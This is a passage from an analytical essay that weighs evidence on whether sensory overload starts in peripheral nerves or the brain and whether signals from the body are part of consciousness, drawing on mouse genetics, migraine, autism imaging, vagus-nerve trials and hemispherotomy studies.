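The best evidence that overload can begin in the peripheral nerves comes from Lauren Orefice, David Ginty and colleagues at Harvard Medical School. Researchers had mostly looked for the causes of autism in the brain, but many autism-linked genes are also active in the dorsal root ganglia. SFARI's *Deficits in peripheral sensory neurons contribute to autism-like behaviors in mice* (2016) describes how the group bred mice that lacked one of two such genes, *Mecp2* or *Gabrb3*, only in their peripheral sensory neurons, leaving working copies in the brain and spinal cord.

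The main test of touch was indirect. A loud burst of noise startles a mouse, but less so if a light puff of air hits its back a quarter of a second earlier. The puff reduced the startle by a larger percentage in the altered mice, which suggests that it had a stronger effect on their nervous systems. These mice also jumped more at the puff alone. In other tests, they spent less time in the exposed centre of an open box, which researchers treat as a sign of anxiety, and showed less preference for an unfamiliar mouse over an object.

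In *Emerging Therapeutic Strategies for Fragile X Syndrome*, Orefice says that deleting the genes in these neurons alone reproduced the over-reactivity of mice that lacked them everywhere. The group also did the reverse experiment with another gene, *Shank3*. Zeliadt reports that mice lacking it everywhere except in their peripheral neurons responded normally to touch, were not anxious and had few social difficulties. The two experiments are stronger evidence together than either is alone, because a fault in the peripheral neurons was enough to cause the over-reactivity, and the same mutation in the brain did not cause it without that fault.

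The fault in the touch neurons depends on the gene. Neurons in the spinal cord normally release the transmitter GABA onto the endings of touch fibres, which reduces the signal the fibres pass on. In touch neurons that lack *Mecp2* or *Gabrb3*, the endings have too few GABA receptors for this to work. As in people born without Nav1.7, the faulty cell is peripheral but the fault disrupts its signalling inside the cord. Touch neurons that lack *Shank3* are instead too excitable.

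Tasnim and colleagues, in the same laboratory, later compared *Gabrb3* with *Nlgn2*, which helps to build inhibitory connections between neurons. They used littermates as controls, and the people running the tests did not know which mice were which. In one startle test, they compared 11 mice lacking *Gabrb3* in their peripheral neurons with 17 controls. The table shows the results of deleting each gene in different places.

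| Gene and place of deletion | Over-reactive to touch at four days | Over-reactive as an adult | Anxiety-like behaviour as an adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gabrb3*, peripheral sensory neurons | yes | yes | yes |
| *Gabrb3*, dorsal horn neurons | not tested | no | no |
| *Nlgn2*, peripheral sensory neurons | not tested | no | no |
| *Nlgn2*, spinal cord | no | yes | no |

An adult mouse can therefore overreact to touch because of a fault in either its peripheral neurons or its spinal cord, and its reaction to an air puff does not show where the fault is.

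### Why the timing of the fault matters

The age at which touch goes wrong seems to matter more than whether the fault is peripheral or spinal. In the table, peripheral faults are associated with anxiety and spinal faults are not, but the peripheral faults also began earlier, because the spinal connections that depend on *Nlgn2* are weak in newborn mice and mature over the following weeks. Experiments with late deletion separate the two explanations. When the group deleted *Mecp2* or *Shank3* in peripheral neurons at 28 days, the mice became over-reactive to touch but not noticeably more anxious. Schaffler and colleagues describe the mice's social problems as milder, while Tasnim and colleagues say there were no major ones.

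Repairing the fault late had a matching effect. Restoring *Mecp2* or *Shank3* in the peripheral neurons of 28-day-old mice reduced their reactions to touch and some of their social difficulties, but not their anxiety. The touch neurons were evidently still causing the over-reactivity. They had apparently started the anxiety but were not maintaining it. The researchers found brain changes that could maintain it, including fewer of one type of inhibitory neuron in the amygdala.

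### A drug that stays mostly outside the brain

If overactive touch neurons cause these problems, quietening them should help. In *Targeting Peripheral Somatosensory Neurons to Improve Tactile-Related Phenotypes in ASD Models* (2019), Orefice's group tested isoguvacine, an experimental drug that activates GABA receptors. A single dose reduced over-reactivity to touch in six kinds of mice, five with different mutations and one exposed to an immune reaction in the womb. When mice lacking *Mecp2* or *Shank3* throughout the body received the drug daily for six weeks from birth, they were less anxious than untreated mutants and had fewer social problems, but their memory, movement and excessive grooming did not improve.

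Isoguvacine may not stay out of the brain completely. Harvard Office of Technology Development's *Decoding touch* says only that the drug is "believed to be incapable" of getting in, and a patent, *Compositions and methods for reducing tactile dysfunction, anxiety, and social impairment* (2025), covers related compounds with reduced entry, which suggests that some isoguvacine does get in. If the drug is also kept out of the spinal cord, it cannot reach the touch fibres' endings there and must act on their cell bodies or on the fibres themselves. The genetic experiments are better evidence about location because they do not depend on where a drug goes.

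A larger problem is that mice can't report what they feel. Jumping at a puff of air might reflect an unpleasant sensation, a strong but neutral one, or a reflex with no sensation at all. Tasnim and colleagues found over-reactivity even on the day before birth. When they used light to activate touch fibres in the forepaws, mice with only one working copy of *Gabrb3* moved more than their normal littermates. Few people would take this movement for distress. In terms of the formulas above, the experiments are good evidence of a stronger response but poor evidence about how bad the touch feels. Ginty told Harvard Medical School that how closely the behaviour resembles anxiety in autistic people is "up for debate".

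Hypersensitivity in mice does not always originate in the peripheral nerves. Schaffler and colleagues report that mice with a mutation that causes Angelman syndrome, a severe developmental disorder, over-reacted to painful stimuli, but mice with the same gene deleted only in the dorsal root ganglia did not. In *Fmr1* mice, neurons in the touch cortex failed to adapt to repeated stroking of the whiskers, though the fault could have begun earlier in the sensory pathway. Huzard, Oliva and colleagues (2025), in *Primary sensory neuron dysfunction underlying mechanical itch hypersensitivity*, report a more complicated peripheral fault in mice with a *Shank3* mutation, which scratched too much when something pressed lightly on their skin. Their slow touch fibres responded too little, yet silencing their fast touch fibres stopped the excess itch. Excess sensation may sometimes result from reduced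 activity in fibres that normally restrain others.

Trials in people have been slow to follow. *Novel approach to treating tactile hypersensitivity in patients with autism-spectrum disorders* (Perry, 2020) describes a Harvard project, funded by the investment firm Deerfield Management, to develop such a drug. Find Trial's *How touch sensitivity affects brain development in autism*, last reviewed in June 2026, lists follow-up work as laboratory research, and no trial of isoguvacine in autistic people appears to have reported results. Even a successful drug would probably help only some autistic people. Orefice says in Mass General Research Institute's *A Matter of Touch* (2019) that "touch is not the only issue in autism".

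### Light and headache in blind people

Unlike the mice, blind people with migraine can say what they feel while their eyes send little or nothing to the brain. Rodrigo Noseda and colleagues studied 20 such people for *A neural mechanism for exacerbation of headache by light* (2010). Fourteen could tell light from dark but could not see images, and light made the headaches of all 14 worse. The other six, who had lost their eyes or had severe damage to the optic nerve, could not perceive light, and it did not affect their headaches. If perceiving light were unrelated to whether it worsened headaches, the chance that the six unaffected people would be exactly the six who could not perceive light would be 1 in 38,760, because there are 38,760 ways to choose six people from 20.

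Someone who cannot tell whether a lamp is on has little opportunity to notice that lamps make headaches worse. *Photophobia in migraine* describes a case that partly addresses this problem. A woman without migraine had lost all conscious perception of light after surgery for a tumour, but still reported discomfort when doctors shone a light into her eyes. Her eyes could apparently cause discomfort without causing any sensation of brightness.

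The likely source is a small group of cells in the retina that contain melanopsin, a light-sensitive pigment. These cells help set the body clock and pupil size, and they can survive after the rods and cones have degenerated. In rats, Noseda and colleagues found neurons in the thalamus that responded both to light and to stimulation of the dura, the membrane around the brain where migraine pain is thought to arise. These neurons sent fibres to areas of cortex involved in touch and vision. Light could therefore intensify a headache by acting on neurons that are already carrying pain signals.

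In sighted people, rods and cones may matter too. *Light-eye-body axis* lists a later human study that traced the effect to cones. *Hypersensitivity of Intrinsically Photosensitive Retinal Ganglion Cells in Migraine* reports that patients' pupils had an exaggerated response to blue light, which excites melanopsin. Its conclusion that the retinal cells are hypersensitive is plausible, but the pupil reflex also runs through the brainstem, and a change there could exaggerate the response too.

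None of this is evidence about the peripheral nerves in the sense used here. The retina grows out of the embryonic brain, and the optic nerve is a tract of the central nervous system, although both lie outside the skull's main cavity. Noseda's results show that an experience can depend on signals that come from outside the brain proper but not from the periphery. Aranyosi counts the retina as peripheral when he discusses colour, so he could cite the results in support of his view, but they are equally consistent with the eye being only a cause of the experience.

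### Nerve fibres that may carry painful sound

The auditory nerve, unlike the optic nerve, is a peripheral nerve. Between 90% and 95% of its sensory neurons are type I fibres, which carry the details of what a person hears. The rest are thin, unmyelinated type II fibres. *Damage-evoked signals in cochlear neurons and supporting cells* (Wood, Nowak and Fuchs, 2024) discusses the proposal that type II fibres are the ear's pain fibres. These fibres look like the skin's C fibres and share some of their chemistry. Damaged cells in the cochlea, the spiral organ of hearing, release ATP, which excites type II fibres.

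The location of one of these chemical markers provides further support. CGRP, a molecule also found in pain fibres, appears in type II fibres mainly at the end of the cochlea that loud noise damages most easily, according to *Characterization of transgenic mouse lines*. *Prior Acoustic Trauma Alters Type II Afferent Activity in the Mouse Cochlea* reports that type II fibres in adult mice responded for a long time to local damage, and that some responses came unusually late in mice with earlier noise injuries.

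Other researchers proposed that type II fibres instead trigger a reflex that adjusts the ear's sensitivity to quiet sounds. Their evidence was that certain mutant mice seemed to lack both the fibres and the reflex. *Type II Cochlear Ganglion Neurons Do Not Drive the Olivocochlear Reflex* re-examined these mice and found that they still had the fibres and that the reflex failed because of a fault in the nerves running from the brain to the ear. This removes an objection to the pain proposal but does not confirm the proposal.

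Healthy type II fibres respond only to loud sound, but people with hyperacusis may feel pain from a rustling bag. For these fibres to explain the pain, damage would have to make them much more sensitive, as sunburn does to nociceptors in the skin. The late responses in mice are not clear evidence of this. The main alternative is that the brain amplifies sound signals more after it loses some input from the ear. Both mechanisms could be present in the same person.

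### Brain responses that do not fade

Sensory over-responsivity is an unusually strong negative reaction to ordinary stimuli. *Beyond decibels alone* describes a brain-imaging study by Shulamite Green and colleagues of 19 autistic and 19 non-autistic people aged 9 to 17. Mildly unpleasant sounds and touches produced more activity in the primary sensory cortices and amygdala of the autistic group than in those of the other group. In autistic participants whose parents reported over-responsivity, this activity also declined less as the stimuli continued. In autistic participants without over-responsivity, activity in the amygdala and the orbitofrontal cortex tended to change in opposite directions. The orbitofrontal cortex may have been suppressing the amygdala's response.

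If so, two autistic people could receive similar signals but differ in how well they regulate their reactions, which corresponds to reactivity in the formulas. But dividing 19 people into subgroups leaves very few in each, and all were verbally fluent. Stronger activity in the sensory cortex could also result from stronger nerve signals, which the scanner did not record. *Age-related changes in neural responses to sensory stimulation in autism* compared a larger sample of 52 autistic and 41 non-autistic young people. The groups differed widely before the teenage years and less afterwards, and older autistic participants showed more activity in regions involved in regulating emotion. This fits the idea that some people learn to manage over-responsivity, although the study compared people of different ages rather than following the same people over time.

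Studies using other methods have also found weak habituation. *Autism Spectrum Disorder and auditory sensory alterations* describes a study in which participants heard repeated beeps. Over the session, sweating steadily decreased in typically developing participants, as the researchers had predicted, but increased in autistic participants. *Light and sound hypersensitivity in autism spectrum disorder* reports a study by Millin and colleagues in which autistic people had a stronger and more sustained response in the auditory cortex but not in the visual cortex. In *Comparative study of ERP habituation to tones and fearful vocalizations*, autistic participants' brain responses to plain tones faded less than other people's, and those whose responses faded least tended to be the most hypersensitive. The researchers had expected a larger difference for frightened voices and found none. This is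 weak evidence against the idea that emotion is the underlying cause, though the difference for tones appeared in only one region of the scalp.

A fault in the peripheral neurons can weaken habituation and look like a failure of the brain to filter. Tasnim and colleagues gave four-day-old mouse pups ten identical puffs of air. Most normal pups reacted less by the end, but fewer did so among those lacking *Gabrb3* only in their peripheral neurons. Autistic people are also not always in a state of high alert. *Psychophysiological Arousal and Auditory Sensitivity in a Cross-Clinical Sample* cites studies of resting pupil size, a measure of arousal, in which some found larger pupils in autistic people, some found smaller pupils, and some found no difference.

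### Several senses at once

Fibromyalgia, which can make light, sound and pressure all unpleasant, is harder to explain by a fault in the nerves. Touch neurons, the auditory nerve and the retina are separate structures, so a fault in one type of nerve fibre cannot affect all three senses. Something they share must have changed, and the brain is the obvious candidate.

Patients' brains might amplify signals from every sense, or they might react with more distress to signals of normal strength. Brain scans taken during harmless sights and sounds could help distinguish these possibilities. Amplification should make patients' visual and auditory areas respond more strongly than other people's, but greater distress could occur without a stronger response in those areas.

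A peripheral cause is still possible if it can reach many nerves. An antibody in the blood might affect sensory ganglia throughout the body, and the autism-linked mutations are present in every cell. But an antibody that acted only on those ganglia would not easily explain sensitivity to light, because signals from the retina don't pass through them on the way to the brain. Years of pain from overactive nociceptors might also leave a person exhausted and on guard against any strong stimulus. A peripheral fault in one sense would then lead to a central change that affects all of them. Measuring whether sensitivity to light falls when treatment relieves a person's pain would help test this.

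Migraine is clearer evidence for a shared central cause. Aversion to light, sound and smell can build up within hours and fade as the attack ends. Separate faults in the eyes, ears and nose would be very unlikely to appear and clear up together.

### Attention and the capacity to be conscious

Sensory overload changes the contents of experience. For example, a hum that would normally go unnoticed becomes loud, unpleasant and impossible to ignore. People also describe losing track of a conversation, or being unable to think or speak, which raises the question of whether overload impairs consciousness itself.

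Sensory overload sounds mostly like a loss of control over attention. *Light and sound hypersensitivity in autism spectrum disorder* cites a study by Hudac and colleagues of 108 autistic and 34 other participants, in which new sounds produced a larger P3a in the autistic group. The P3a is a brain wave that follows when something unexpected captures attention. In global workspace terms, broadcasting still works, but a background hum keeps outcompeting the other person's voice. Attention does not always fail, though. The same review describes an experiment by Keith and colleagues in which noise did not clearly harm autistic teenagers' performance on harder tasks but still put their bodies under strain, so someone who seems to be coping may be working very hard to do so.

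In the most extreme form of sensory overload, which many autistic people call a shutdown, a person may stop speaking or responding for minutes or hours. This is the form most likely to involve a change in consciousness, but people often remember these episodes, including what others said around them. Those memories suggest that they remained conscious throughout but could not act on what they were experiencing. Memory is weaker evidence about any moments they cannot recall, so a better test would be to compare brain activity during a shutdown with the same person's activity in sleep and in ordinary wakefulness.

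## Body signals and being conscious at all

Most of the evidence so far concerns particular experiences, such as a pain or a phantom hand. Some researchers make the broader claim that signals from the body help to make a person conscious at all. This claim is mainly about interoception, the sensing and processing of the body's internal state, including heartbeat, breathing and gut activity.

Body signals could matter to consciousness in three ways. They might keep the brain awake. They might give experience its point of view, the sense that it is happening to someone. Or they might be part of what makes up consciousness, so that a brain without them would feel nothing even if it were awake and otherwise working normally. Only the third possibility conflicts with the brain-centred account, because body signals could do the first two things just by affecting the brain.

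### Damasio on feeling as a mixture of body and nerve

The neurologist Antonio Damasio thinks consciousness began with what he calls homeostatic feelings, such as hunger, thirst, pain and well-being. An animal senses how well its body is doing through these feelings. *Sensing, feeling and consciousness* (2024) calls them the "inaugural" events of consciousness. According to *Feeling and Knowing. Making Minds Conscious*, a review of one of Damasio's books, he regards them as "at once mental and physical".

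Singer and Damasio (2025), in *The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness*, base this view on the anatomy of nerve fibres. Myelin largely seals a fibre off from the fluid around it, but about 80% of the fibres in the vagus nerve, which connects the brainstem with the heart, lungs and gut, have no myelin. Chemicals from nearby tissue can therefore act on them anywhere along their length. They may cause voltage changes too small to set off an impulse but large enough to alter how much transmitter the fibre releases. The electric field of one fibre may also influence its tightly bundled neighbours, an effect called ephaptic coupling. Singer and Damasio conclude that body and nervous system "comingle", and that a feeling is a mixture of the two.

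They also point to parts of the brain that lack the usual barrier between blood and nerve tissue. One, the area postrema, detects toxins in the blood and can trigger vomiting. Damasio has elsewhere made a similar point about the dorsal root ganglia, whose blood vessels are also unusually leaky. The ganglia would be better evidence that the peripheral nervous system contributes to feeling, because the area postrema is part of the brain.

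A problem for the argument is that small voltage changes fade within a few millimetres, while a vagal fibre from the stomach is tens of centimetres long. Signals from the stomach must therefore travel most of the way as ordinary impulses, even if local chemistry affects when those impulses start. Singer and Damasio also acknowledge that nobody has confirmed ephaptic coupling in the interoceptive system.

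Nerve fibres can lack myelin without producing feeling. The sympathetic fibres that narrow blood vessels in the skin are mostly unmyelinated, and they carry commands outward without producing any sensation of their own. *The Four Realms of Existence. A New Theory of Being Human*, a review of a book by the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, notes that he describes much the same loops between the organs and the brain without mentioning feelings.

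Even if the physiology is all correct, the theory faces the same objection as other embodied theories: close contact with the brain does not make the body part of the experience. Singer and Damasio write that feelings arise from "the brain's representation of the body's internal state", which a defender of the brain-centred account could accept. To show that the body is part of the feeling, Singer and Damasio would need a reason to think that the same brain activity without the comingling would feel different or not be felt at all.

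### Craig on the insula and Seth on prediction

The neuroanatomist Bud Craig traced a pathway from the small fibres that serve the skin, muscles and organs, through lamina I of the spinal cord and the thalamus, to the back of the insula. He classed pain with hunger, itch and warmth as a feeling about the condition of the body. He proposed that the front of the insula processes signals from this pathway again and combines them with information about the person's emotions and circumstances, producing a feeling of being a self at that moment.

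A patient known as Roger remained awake and self-aware, and still felt pain, after a brain infection destroyed almost all of both insulas and much of the anterior cingulate cortex. His case is evidence against the view that consciousness depends on the insula. It is also consistent with Singer and Damasio's proposal that the basis of the self is in the brainstem, particularly in the nucleus tractus solitarius, where vagal signals arrive. *When does consciousness arise?* (2026) extends their proposal to the periaqueductal grey, a brainstem region that helps to control pain. Roger's case does not test either proposal, because his brainstem was intact.

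In 2009, Sahib Khalsa and colleagues also tested how Roger felt his own heartbeat, using a drug that makes the heart pound. He felt the pounding, but not after they numbed the skin of his chest. Healthy volunteers still felt it with numb skin. People evidently feel their heartbeat through at least two routes, one through the skin and another that probably needs the insula or the neighbouring areas that Roger had lost.

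In his theory of interoceptive inference, Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, proposes that the brain constantly guesses what is causing the signals from the heart, lungs and gut, and corrects the guess when the signals differ from what it predicted. The theory also holds that emotions and the feeling of having a body are the content of these guesses. In one experiment, Seth and colleagues showed people a virtual image of their hand that changed colour in or out of time with their heartbeat. The hand felt more like their own when the changes matched their heartbeat.

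Seth's theory gives the body an important part in experience, but is compatible with the brain-centred account. The guess occurs in the brain, and signals from the body only correct it. If those signals stopped, the guess might persist for a while, as a phantom arm persists in its last known position after a nerve block.

### Heartbeats and seeing a faint stimulus

Catherine Tallon-Baudry and Hyeong-Dong Park think that the heart and gut give experience its point of view. Both organs generate their own electrical rhythm and send signals to the brain throughout life. Tallon-Baudry, Campana and colleagues (2018) propose in *The neural monitoring of visceral inputs, rather than attention* that the brain uses these signals to define the organism as a single thing, and that this gives experience a subject, the "I" in "I have seen the stimulus". Under this proposal, people do not need to feel their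 heart or stomach for the brain to use the signals this way.

To test for a link between body signals and consciousness, researchers measure the heartbeat-evoked response, the brain activity that follows each heartbeat. This response is tiny, so they average recordings over many beats. Random noise shrinks with the square root of the number of beats, so averaging over 100 beats cuts the noise to a tenth.

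In 2014, Park, Tallon-Baudry and colleagues asked 17 people to look for a striped pattern so faint that they saw it on some trials and missed it on others. They recorded the brain's magnetic field before the pattern appeared. Heartbeat-evoked responses were larger before trials on which people saw the pattern. Detection rates varied by 5 to 10 percentage points with the size of the response. In an earlier experiment with similar patterns, directing people's attention to the right place had made a difference of 9 points. Heart rate, blood pressure, breathing and pupil size did not differ between seen and missed trials, so the difference seems to have been in the brain's response rather than in the heart.

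People might report a pattern more often because they see better or because they become more willing to say yes. Researchers distinguish these with two quantities, sensitivity (*d*′) and criterion (*c*). The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on a normal curve:

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

Park and colleagues found that people were better at telling whether a pattern was present or absent when their heartbeat-evoked response was larger. This sensitivity rose by 8%, while their criterion, or how readily they reported a pattern, did not change. The researchers took this to mean that people saw better.

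However, false alarms occurred on only 2.6% of the trials without a pattern, which makes the two explanations hard to tell apart. For example, people might detect the pattern half the time after a weak heartbeat response and 57% of the time after a strong one. If false alarms stay at 2.6%, people are seeing better, and sensitivity rises from 1.94 to 2.12, or about 9%. If people are only readier to say yes, sensitivity stays at 1.94 and false alarms rise to 3.9%. The two explanations would then differ by only about one false alarm per hundred trials without a pattern.

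*Heart–brain interactions shape somatosensory perception and evoked potentials* (2020) later found the opposite relationship for touch. After larger heartbeat-evoked responses, people were less likely to detect a faint touch, apparently because they had become more cautious about saying they felt one. The researchers suggested that attention had turned towards the inside of the body. Tallon-Baudry and colleagues had rejected that explanation for vision because it predicts more misses, which is what the touch experiment found. If the response supplied the subject of experience, it should help people to feel things as well as see them.

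*The Mind From Within* (2026) reports that people find it harder to see stimuli presented in time with their heartbeat, and that this effect disappears after damage to the front of the insula. The heart can make a stimulus easier or harder to detect, depending on what researchers measure.

Tallon-Baudry and colleagues describe two other experiments more closely related to the idea of a self. Researchers interrupted people's daydreams and asked how much each thought was about themselves. In both experiments, heartbeat-evoked responses in the middle of the frontal lobe varied with the answer. In the one that used electrodes inside the brains of people with epilepsy, this relationship held for single thoughts. The responses did not vary with how emotional the thoughts were.

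All of this evidence is correlational, as Tallon-Baudry and colleagues acknowledge. Something else, such as a brief change in brain chemistry, could affect both the brain's response to the heart and the ability to see a faint pattern. The participants were also fully conscious throughout, and someone who missed the pattern still saw the screen from a point of view. The vision experiment therefore gives much more evidence about what gets into experience than about whether there is a subject to have it.

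### Heartbeat responses in unresponsive patients

People with severe brain injuries differ more clearly in whether they are conscious. Some open their eyes but respond only by reflex, a condition called unresponsive wakefulness syndrome or the vegetative state. Others are in a minimally conscious state and show small but repeatable signs of awareness, such as following a moving object with their eyes.

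Candia-Rivera, Annen and colleagues (2021), in *Neural responses to heartbeats detect residual signs of consciousness during resting state*, trained a computer program to distinguish the two groups using five-minute scalp recordings from 38 patients, then tested it on another 30. They classified each patient by a scan of the brain's glucose use rather than by behaviour, because a conscious patient may be unable to move.

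The program classified 87% of the test patients correctly. But 24 of the 30 were minimally conscious, so labelling every patient minimally conscious would have scored 80%. The program identified 23 of those 24 and only three of the six unresponsive patients. In a group of six, one more or one fewer correct answer would change the success rate by 17 percentage points. The researchers also excluded 61 of their original 129 patients because they could not extract a clean heart signal from the recordings.

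The program also worked, though less accurately, on stretches of recording chosen without regard to the heartbeat, so much of what it learned was probably about the general state of the brain. *Conscious processing of global and local auditory irregularities causes differentiated heartbeat-evoked responses* (2023) reports that heartbeat responses while patients listen to irregular sounds also help separate the two groups. *Heartbeat-evoked potentials reveal interoceptive dysfunction in clinical disorders* (2026) calls the heartbeat response a reliable marker of remaining consciousness, which seems premature because the program misclassified half of the unresponsive patients in the test group.

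Even a perfect marker of consciousness would only be correlated with it. A badly injured brain responds weakly to many things, including sounds, so a weak response to the heartbeat could be another result of the injury that took away consciousness.

### Stimulating the vagus nerve

Better evidence would come from changing the signals from the body and checking whether consciousness changes. *Restoring consciousness with vagus nerve stimulation* (2017) describes an attempt at this in a 35-year-old man who had been in a vegetative state for 15 years. Surgeons implanted a device that sent pulses of current into his vagus nerve. His score on the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised, which runs from 0 to 23, rose from 5 to 10. Williams, writing in *The Scientist*, reported that the man was still paralysed and unable to speak, and that experts warned against drawing conclusions from one patient.

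A branch of the vagus nerve also serves the skin of the outer ear, where doctors can stimulate it without surgery. *Transauricular vagus nerve stimulation for patients with disorders of consciousness* (Zhou, Kang and colleagues, 2023) reports the first randomised trial, in which 57 patients received real or sham stimulation for half an hour twice a day, six days a week, for four weeks. The table shows their average scores on the same scale afterwards.

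| Patients | Real stimulation | Sham | *P* value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 57 | 10.93 | 9.28 | 0.198 |
| Minimally conscious (32) | 14.63 | 12.62 | 0.035 |
| Unresponsive (25) | 6.00 | 5.15 | 0.330 |

The overall difference could easily be due to chance. The result for minimally conscious patients is more promising, but it comes from a subgroup whose members were already conscious to some degree. The same hospital then ran a trial in 50 minimally conscious patients, which Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2023) report in *The efficacy and safety of transcutaneous auricular vagus nerve stimulation*. Scores were significantly better with real stimulation after three and four weeks, but not after one or two.

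Mei, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transcutaneous auricular vagus nerve stimulation for disorders of consciousness*, warn that the trials share a registration number and may share patients. Shared patients are less likely because the first trial stopped recruiting in October 2022 and the second started in January 2023. But both trials came from one hospital, and results from larger trials, including one planned for 382 patients, are not yet available.

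These trials are experiments, so a clear benefit would be evidence that the stimulation caused it. That benefit would not support the theory that the heart and gut supply the subject of experience, because twenty identical pulses a second from the skin of the ear carry no information about the state of any internal organ. The usual explanation is that the pulses reach the nucleus tractus solitarius and then the locus coeruleus, which releases noradrenaline widely in the brain and makes it more alert, much as a loud alarm does.

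### When body signals are lost

If consciousness is partly made up of body signals, losing most of them should at least diminish it. Several conditions remove some of these signals, but none removes them all.

| Condition | What the brain loses | What usually remains |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of large sensory fibres | Touch and position sense below the neck | Pain, temperature, the vagus nerve, sensation from the head |
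| Complete spinal cord injury high in the neck | All signals that travel up the cord from below the injury | The vagus nerve, sensation from the face |
| Pure autonomic failure | Much of its control over the heart and blood vessels, and so feedback from changes in them | Most sensory nerves, including those from the organs |
| Locked-in syndrome | Nearly all voluntary movement, and so feedback from it | Sight, hearing, signals from the organs, and often touch and pain |
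| Spinal anaesthesia | Signals from the legs and lower trunk, for a few hours | The arms and head, the vagus nerve |

In all five, hormones and other substances in the blood still reach the brain.

Ian Waterman lost touch and position sense below the neck at 19 after an infection in 1971. At first he could not control his limbs and felt disconnected from his body. He slowly learned to move again by watching what he was doing, and could fall if the lights went out. He was conscious throughout. His case suggests that touch and position signals contribute a good deal to the feeling of having a body but very little to being conscious. However, he could still feel pain, warmth and cold, which are carried by the small fibres that matter most to Damasio and Craig.

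A complete injury high in the neck removes signals from the small fibres as well. People with such injuries may need a machine to breathe, yet they think, talk and feel emotion. In 1966, the psychologist George Hohmann, who had a spinal cord injury, reported that men with higher injuries described a greater loss of anger and fear. Later studies with comparison groups mostly found little or no such loss. A defender of Damasio can point out that the vagus nerve bypasses the cord and still carries signals from the body to the brain. This also makes the cases of leg pain after a complete injury harder to interpret.

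Pure autonomic failure mainly damages outgoing nerves. The heart no longer races properly when a person is frightened, so the sensory nerves carry fewer signals of change back to the brain. Some researchers have found slightly blunted emotions in these patients, but the patients are plainly conscious. This counts against the idea that consciousness needs signals of change in the body, though not against the view of Tallon-Baudry and colleagues, who think a steady rhythm of signals is enough.

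Tallon-Baudry and colleagues argue that signals from the muscles and joints cannot be the whole basis of the self, because patients with locked-in syndrome are conscious without any feedback from movement. These patients do lack feedback from their own actions, but many can still feel someone move their arm, because the usual cause is a stroke at the front of the brainstem, which often spares the sensory pathways behind it.

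People stay conscious under spinal anaesthesia, but they tend to become drowsy and need less of a sedative to fall asleep. This is most likely because signals from the body normally help to keep the brain alert, although the anaesthetic itself might contribute. The drowsiness doesn't show that these signals are part of consciousness, just as becoming drowsy while lying still in the dark doesn't show that light is.

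Replacing the heart can also remove the heartbeat. In 2011, surgeons in Houston gave Craig Lewis, a man dying of heart disease, two pumps that moved his blood in a continuous stream. He had no heartbeat or pulse, but he woke up and talked to his family. Consciousness therefore doesn't require an ongoing heartbeat. But his stomach still had its rhythm, and his brain had already had decades of heartbeats to learn from. His case is therefore compatible with versions of the theory in which any one organ is enough, or in which the organs are needed only during development.

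Blocking every signal from the organs to the brain is much harder. Tallon-Baudry and colleagues list routes from the heart to the brain through the vagus nerve, another cranial nerve, the spinal cord and the skin of the chest, and changes in blood pressure may also affect brain cells directly. They mention a patient with damage to the nucleus tractus solitarius on both sides of the brainstem who had episodes of disorientation. But the damage extended to other structures, and his blood pressure fluctuated widely, which can cause confusion by itself.

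In the 1930s, the physiologist Frédéric Bremer found that cats still went through cycles of sleep and waking after he cut their spinal cord just below the brain. When he cut higher, through the midbrain, the brain's activity looked like permanent sleep. In the late 1950s, Giuseppe Moruzzi's group in Pisa cut between these levels, just in front of where the nerves from the face enter the brainstem. The forebrain received no nerve signals from the body, organs or face, only those for sight and smell. Its electrical activity resembled wakefulness more of the time than in a normal cat, and the animals followed moving objects with their eyes.

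A cat's brain can apparently stay awake without nerve signals from the organs, as long as enough of the upper brainstem remains attached. The cats could not report whether they felt anything, and chemicals in their blood still reached the brain. But if following an object with the eyes is a sign of experience, as doctors assume in minimally conscious patients, these experiments are the strongest evidence against the claim that nerve signals from the body are constituents of consciousness in general. They are weaker evidence against Aranyosi, whose hypothesis covers only states typical of sensory processes. He could say that the cats' visual experience still had its own sense organ, the retina.

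### Hemispheres cut off from the rest of the brain

Hemispherotomy, a treatment for severe childhood epilepsy, isolates living human cortex much more completely. Surgeons cut the connections of the diseased hemisphere but leave it in the skull with its blood supply, and the child relies on the other hemisphere. The isolated hemisphere receives no signals from the body or the outside world, except in some cases from the nose, and it cannot move anything. Some researchers have wondered whether it might be an "island of awareness", perhaps with something like dreams.

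Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, examined scalp recordings from ten awake children before and after surgery. The surgery disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of them and a large part of a hemisphere in the other three. Afterward, the isolated cortex produced large slow waves, at fewer than two cycles per second, of the kind that dominate deep sleep, and these were still present up to three years later.

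The researchers also measured the spectral exponent, which describes how steeply the power of brain activity falls as its frequency rises. With an exponent of −2, power falls to a quarter each time the frequency doubles, and with −3 it falls to an eighth. The fall is usually steeper in deep sleep, under anaesthesia and in the vegetative state. In all ten children, it became steeper in the isolated cortex after surgery. The average exponent there was then between the values for 44 healthy children in the two deeper stages of non-REM sleep. In the connected hemisphere, the exponent stayed close to waking values.

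The operation cuts the cortex off from the thalamus and from the brainstem cells whose chemicals keep it awake, as well as from the body, so the sleep-like state that follows may not be due to the loss of body signals. Colombo and colleagues think the loss of thalamic and brainstem input is the main cause, because the healthy hemisphere lost all its connections to its partner and did not slow down significantly. Moruzzi's cats support this explanation, since they lost nearly all signals from the body but kept part of the brainstem's arousal system and stayed awake. The isolated hemisphere also still receives hormones and immune molecules through its blood, so it has not lost every influence of the body.

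The slow waves don't prove that the isolated cortex is unconscious, either. People woken from non-REM sleep report a dream 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the study, and people with Angelman syndrome are conscious despite prominent slow waves. Colombo and colleagues, who include Seth, conclude only that the recordings are consistent with absent or reduced awareness. The slow waves were also smaller and longer than those of ordinary sleep, and the faster bursts that the thalamus normally adds were missing.

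If an isolated hemisphere turned out to dream, Damasio would have a serious problem, because the hemisphere would have no neural connection to the brainstem regions that he thinks generate feeling. Such dreaming would not refute Aranyosi, who excludes dreams from his hypothesis. A more informative experiment would restore the missing arousal chemicals to an animal's isolated cortex without restoring signals from the body. If the complex activity of a waking brain then replaced the slow waves, the loss of body signals could not be the cause of the sleep-like state. The experiment would still not show whether the reawakened cortex felt anything.

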